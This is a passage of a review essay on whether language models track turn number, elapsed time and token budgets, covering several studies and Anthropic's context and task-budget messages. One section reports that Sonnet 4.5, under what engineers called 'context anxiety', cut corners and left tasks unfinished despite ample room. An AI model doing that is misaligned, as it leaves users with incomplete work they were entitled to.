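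The researchers collected 1,864 conversations covering 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to live auctions. They made three versions of each, differing only in the time that passed before the final question. People then judged whether the assistant should call the tool, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference. They tested 18 models on these cases, with and without timestamps.

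The score averages a model's accuracy on cases where people preferred a tool call and cases where they preferred a direct answer, so guessing gives 50%. The best score was just over 55% without timestamps, and no model exceeded 65% with them. Most models made more tool calls in both kinds of case when given timestamps.

Cheng and colleagues also divided the conversations into groups of up to 7 turns, 8 to 12 turns, and 13 or more. In every model, tool calls became more frequent as the number of turns rose, with or without timestamps. The extra calls were often unnecessary, so scores dipped in the longest conversations. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models may treat the number of turns as a sign that earlier information is out of date.

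To check whether elapsed time could explain the trend, they compared conversations with similar gaps before the final question, about three minutes in one group and about three days in the other. Tool calls rose with the number of turns in both groups. (Their description of the three-day group includes some gaps that averaged three hours under their own settings, which is probably a slip.) The results without timestamps also make elapsed time an unlikely explanation, because the three versions of a conversation are then identical and the length of the gap cannot affect the model's decision.

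A more serious problem is that the researchers did not hold token length or content fixed. Conversations with more turns usually have more tokens, so the old tool result may be further back. A model might call the tool again only because it has trouble finding that result.

The conversations also follow a few basic plots, some of which need more turns than others. In one plot, the user keeps booking places until none are left and then asks for another. By then the conversation contains a series of tool calls, and the user is asking the model to act rather than to recall a fact. A model might call the tool again simply because it is continuing the pattern.

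An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the tool result, the final question and the text between them the same, but dividing that text into either two long exchanges or ten short ones. If models called the tool more often after ten exchanges than after two, the number of turns would be a much more convincing explanation. The current result shows that behaviour changes in longer conversations, and turn number is one of several possible causes.

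### Judging how long a reply took

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, asked models about time directly. They propose that models estimate time from the amount of text:

$$T_{\text{wall}} = T_{\text{tok}} \times V$$

Here $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the real time that passes, $T_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens and *V* is the number of seconds per token. *V* is fairly constant for a model's own replies but can be almost anything for a user's messages, because one user might paste in 500 tokens in a second while another spends ten minutes on a single line.

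The researchers showed models 300 pairs of dialogues and asked which reply in each pair took longer to generate. The two dialogues in a pair had the same user prompt but replies of very different lengths. In some tests the researchers added the token counts. In others they added timestamps that showed the longer reply taking less time, which made the shorter reply the correct answer.

| Model | No cues | Token counts | Timestamps that contradict length | Contradictory timestamps and token counts |
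|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8% | 92.7% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3% | 99.9% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

Without cues, every model did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the prompt stated the token counts, so the models' main difficulty was comparing lengths, not connecting length with time. The smaller models relied on length so heavily that they usually ignored timestamps that contradicted it. The last two models in the table, which reason before answering, almost always followed the timestamps.

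Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can perceive the passage of time, but their experiment supports only the narrower claim that models associate longer text with longer generation time. The models compared two finished texts in a prompt and did not have to judge how long their own conversation had lasted. Each dialogue had only one round, so turn number never varied.

Turn number would matter for judging how long a whole conversation took. Of the two 2,000-token example conversations, the 4-turn one has two user messages and the 40-turn one has twenty. Each message adds time for the user to read, think and type, so the 40-turn conversation could easily have taken longer. An estimate based only on total tokens would be the same for both.

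### Why worse answers are not evidence of a turn count

Models often do worse when a user explains a task over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this by splitting 600 instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one original instruction, the user asks how long a boy will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when the boy will be ready for the snowball fight and gives the numbers later.

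Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received the original instruction in one turn. When they received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

A further experiment suggests that turn number does not cause this unreliability. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and using more pieces made little further difference. If turn number were the cause, the problem should have grown as the number of turns increased.

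Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the information. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one turn | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces together, one turn | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a final turn that repeats them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each turn adds a piece and repeats the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |

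Adding a final turn raised the scores by 16 to 18 points, even though it made the conversation longer. Laban and colleagues attribute the original drop mainly to what the models write in the early turns. The models guess at missing details, attempt a full answer too soon and then keep relying on that answer after the user has corrected the premise. Long replies make this worse by introducing more assumptions.

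Even a steady decline in performance over many turns would not show that a model represents turn number, because uncorrected mistakes can accumulate without the model using turn number. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of introducing a mistake that the model never corrects. The chance of making no such mistake is 90% after the two replies in the 4-turn conversation, but only 36% after the twenty replies in the 40-turn one.

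### Token budgets in the prompt

A model doesn't have to work out the length of a conversation if software writes it into the prompt. Anthropic does this for some models to help them manage their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can use at once, including its reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 includes their total budget of 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, the model receives an update such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining".

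Anthropic now says that no other model receives these messages. A slightly earlier version of its *Context windows* page also listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, with budgets of 1 million tokens. Either Anthropic stopped sending the messages to those two models or it corrected the page.

Many later models can receive a different countdown, which Anthropic introduced alongside Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer chooses how many tokens the model should use on a task, and Anthropic's servers tell the model how many are left.

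| Claude models | Automatic messages about remaining context | Countdown if the developer sets a task budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | No, but yes in the earlier documentation | No |
| Opus 4.6 | No | No |
| Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 to 5.2 | No | Yes, in beta |

A task budget covers everything the model does in response to one user message, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the results. In Anthropic's example, a developer sets a budget of 100,000 tokens for a security review. The model uses 5,000 tokens to think and call a tool, which leaves 95,000. The tool's result takes 2,800 tokens and the model's next step takes 4,000, which leaves 88,200. After another result of 1,200 tokens and a final report of 6,000, 81,000 are left. The developer's program sends the full history with every request,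 but the countdown includes each token only once.

The messages about remaining context track conversation length, and the task budget messages track a budget that resets with each new user message, but neither kind gives the turn number.

Some agent software writes a step count into the prompt. Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* describes an open-source program that begins every user message with a line listing the tokens, dollars and steps left. The program stops an agent that exceeds its budget, and the countdown gives the model a chance to finish first. If the program allowed 40 steps and the line showed 4 left, the model could work out without counting delimiters that 36 had passed.

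These messages complicate probing, because a probe that recovers conversation length from Sonnet 4.5's activations might be decoding the number in the latest update. But they also allow a simple causal test. Researchers could change only that number in a transcript, so that one version shows 165,000 tokens remaining and the other shows 10,000. If the model begins to wrap up only in the second version, it is responding to the written number.

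### Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its remaining context

When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its engineers noticed that the model behaved differently as it approached the limit of its context window. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that the model started summarising its work and making quicker decisions. Sometimes it cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

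Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and was "very precise about these wrong estimates", meaning that it gave specific numbers.

Cognition turned on a beta version of the model with a 1-million-token context window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model then behaved normally. This probably worked by changing the stated budget. In early 2026, Anthropic said that the budget message gave 200,000 tokens as standard and 1 million in the beta version. If Cognition's requests included the same messages, a model that had used 150,000 tokens would have read that it had 850,000 left instead of 50,000.

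The model stopped rushing after the change, even though conversations could be just as long and have the same number of turns as before. This suggests that its behaviour depended on how much room it seemed to have left rather than on turn number or token position alone. However, the evidence is an engineering team's observation rather than a controlled experiment, and the beta version may have differed in other ways. Nolan's report does not include the size of the errors or how often the model rushed.

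The messages do not explain why the estimates were too low. The model receives an update only after a tool call and may write a lot of text before the next one, so a model that simply repeated the latest figure would overestimate how much room it had left.

Training may be one cause. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, noted that the model's habits of summarising and keeping notes in files resemble those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and guessed that Anthropic had trained the model with it. If the software used in training summarised conversations well before the context window was full, the model might have learned to expect the context to end too early. Nobody seems to have tested this.

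### Estimating how much a task will need

An agent can use subtraction to find how many tokens are left in its context window, but it has to forecast how many more its task needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents could make that forecast, using five models in four settings: the puzzle game Sokoban, searching for answers to questions, fixing software bugs (SWE-bench), and managing a simulated warehouse.

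Each agent attempted a task while the researchers recorded what it spent at every turn. They then showed the agent the record up to a given turn and its total spending so far, and asked how much more it would need. The agent could give a range or declare the task impossible. Because the prompt gave this total, the experiment did not test whether agents can track their own spending.

The agents' ranges often missed the true figure, and for every model in every setting they were too low more often than too high. The models that solved the most tasks did not necessarily make the best estimates.

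| Model | SWE-bench tasks solved | Ranges containing the true cost: SWE-bench | Search | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Agents were also slow to recognise failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the final fifth. Even so, stopping an agent the first time it declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

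Lin and colleagues' agents tended to carry on too long because they underestimated how many tokens they needed, whereas Sonnet 4.5 stopped too early because it underestimated how many tokens it had available.

Training helped with some of this. After fine-tuning on Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B could tell feasible tasks from impossible ones about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. The share of its ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after further training with reinforcement learning. The 47% that Lin and colleagues present as a ceiling applies only to Sokoban, since the same model reached 56.7% on the search task and 78.5% on the warehouse's costs.

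The warehouse task could have revealed whether agents use turn number, because it always lasts 12 turns. Lin and colleagues compared the agents' estimates with a simple formula that assumes spending continues at the same average rate:

$$\hat R_k = \frac{C_k}{k}\,T - C_k$$

where $C_k$ is the total spent by turn *k* and *T* is the number of turns in the task. An agent that had spent $300 by turn 3 of 12 would be expected to spend another $900. The agents usually beat this formula when they predicted how much warehouse space they would use, especially early on, but the results for money were mixed. Beating the formula shows that an agent has other useful information, such as its plans for the stock, but doesn't reveal whether it also uses *k*.

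### What happens when software shortens the history

Software often removes part of the transcript in long conversations, which makes any count a model takes from it wrong. Anthropic recommends compaction, in which its servers replace earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Chat apps such as claude.ai can also drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. For agents, Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool calls and results as the conversation nears its token limit.

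Suppose the 40-turn example conversation has just ended and the software shortens the first 30 turns. The table assumes that a summary takes 200 tokens and goes into the system prompt.

| After the 40th turn | Full history | First 30 turns deleted | First 30 turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the last token | 1,999 | 499 | 699 |
| Turns visible to the model | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn counter kept by the software | 40 | 40 | 40 |

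Neither the visible delimiters nor token position now gives the true turn number. If the summary were a separate message, it would add a delimiter, and the count would be 11.

When an app drops the oldest messages, the number of turns the model receives eventually stops rising. With 50-token turns and room for 1,000 tokens of history, the model receives 20 turns at turn 20, at turn 40 and at turn 400. It might detect that the conversation seems to begin in the middle, but it can't infer how much is missing unless the remaining text includes that information.

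Some trimming changes token positions without changing the number of turns. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic removes the model's reasoning from earlier turns when the developer sends the history back. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens and writes a 300-token answer, only the answer counts towards the next turn's token positions. The delimiters around the answer remain, so a count of turns would still be correct, but an estimate from token position of how much the model had written would be far too low.

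A counter in the surrounding software avoids these problems, as in Anthropic's task budgets. Normally, the server uses the history it receives to calculate how much of the token budget the model has used. If the developer's program replaces old messages with a summary, the server can no longer count their tokens, so the developer has to track usage and send the remaining budget with each request. In Anthropic's example, the removed messages used 45,000 tokens of a 128,000-token budget, so the program tells the server to continue from 83,000. When Anthropic's servers write the summary partway through a task, they carry over the remaining budget automatically.

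The same approach works for turns if a program writes a turn counter into each prompt, but the developer has to decide what to count. Anthropic treats a message that returns a tool's result as part of the current turn, so an agent that calls ten tools while answering one question would still be in the same turn. A counter that included every message would have gone up by at least twenty.
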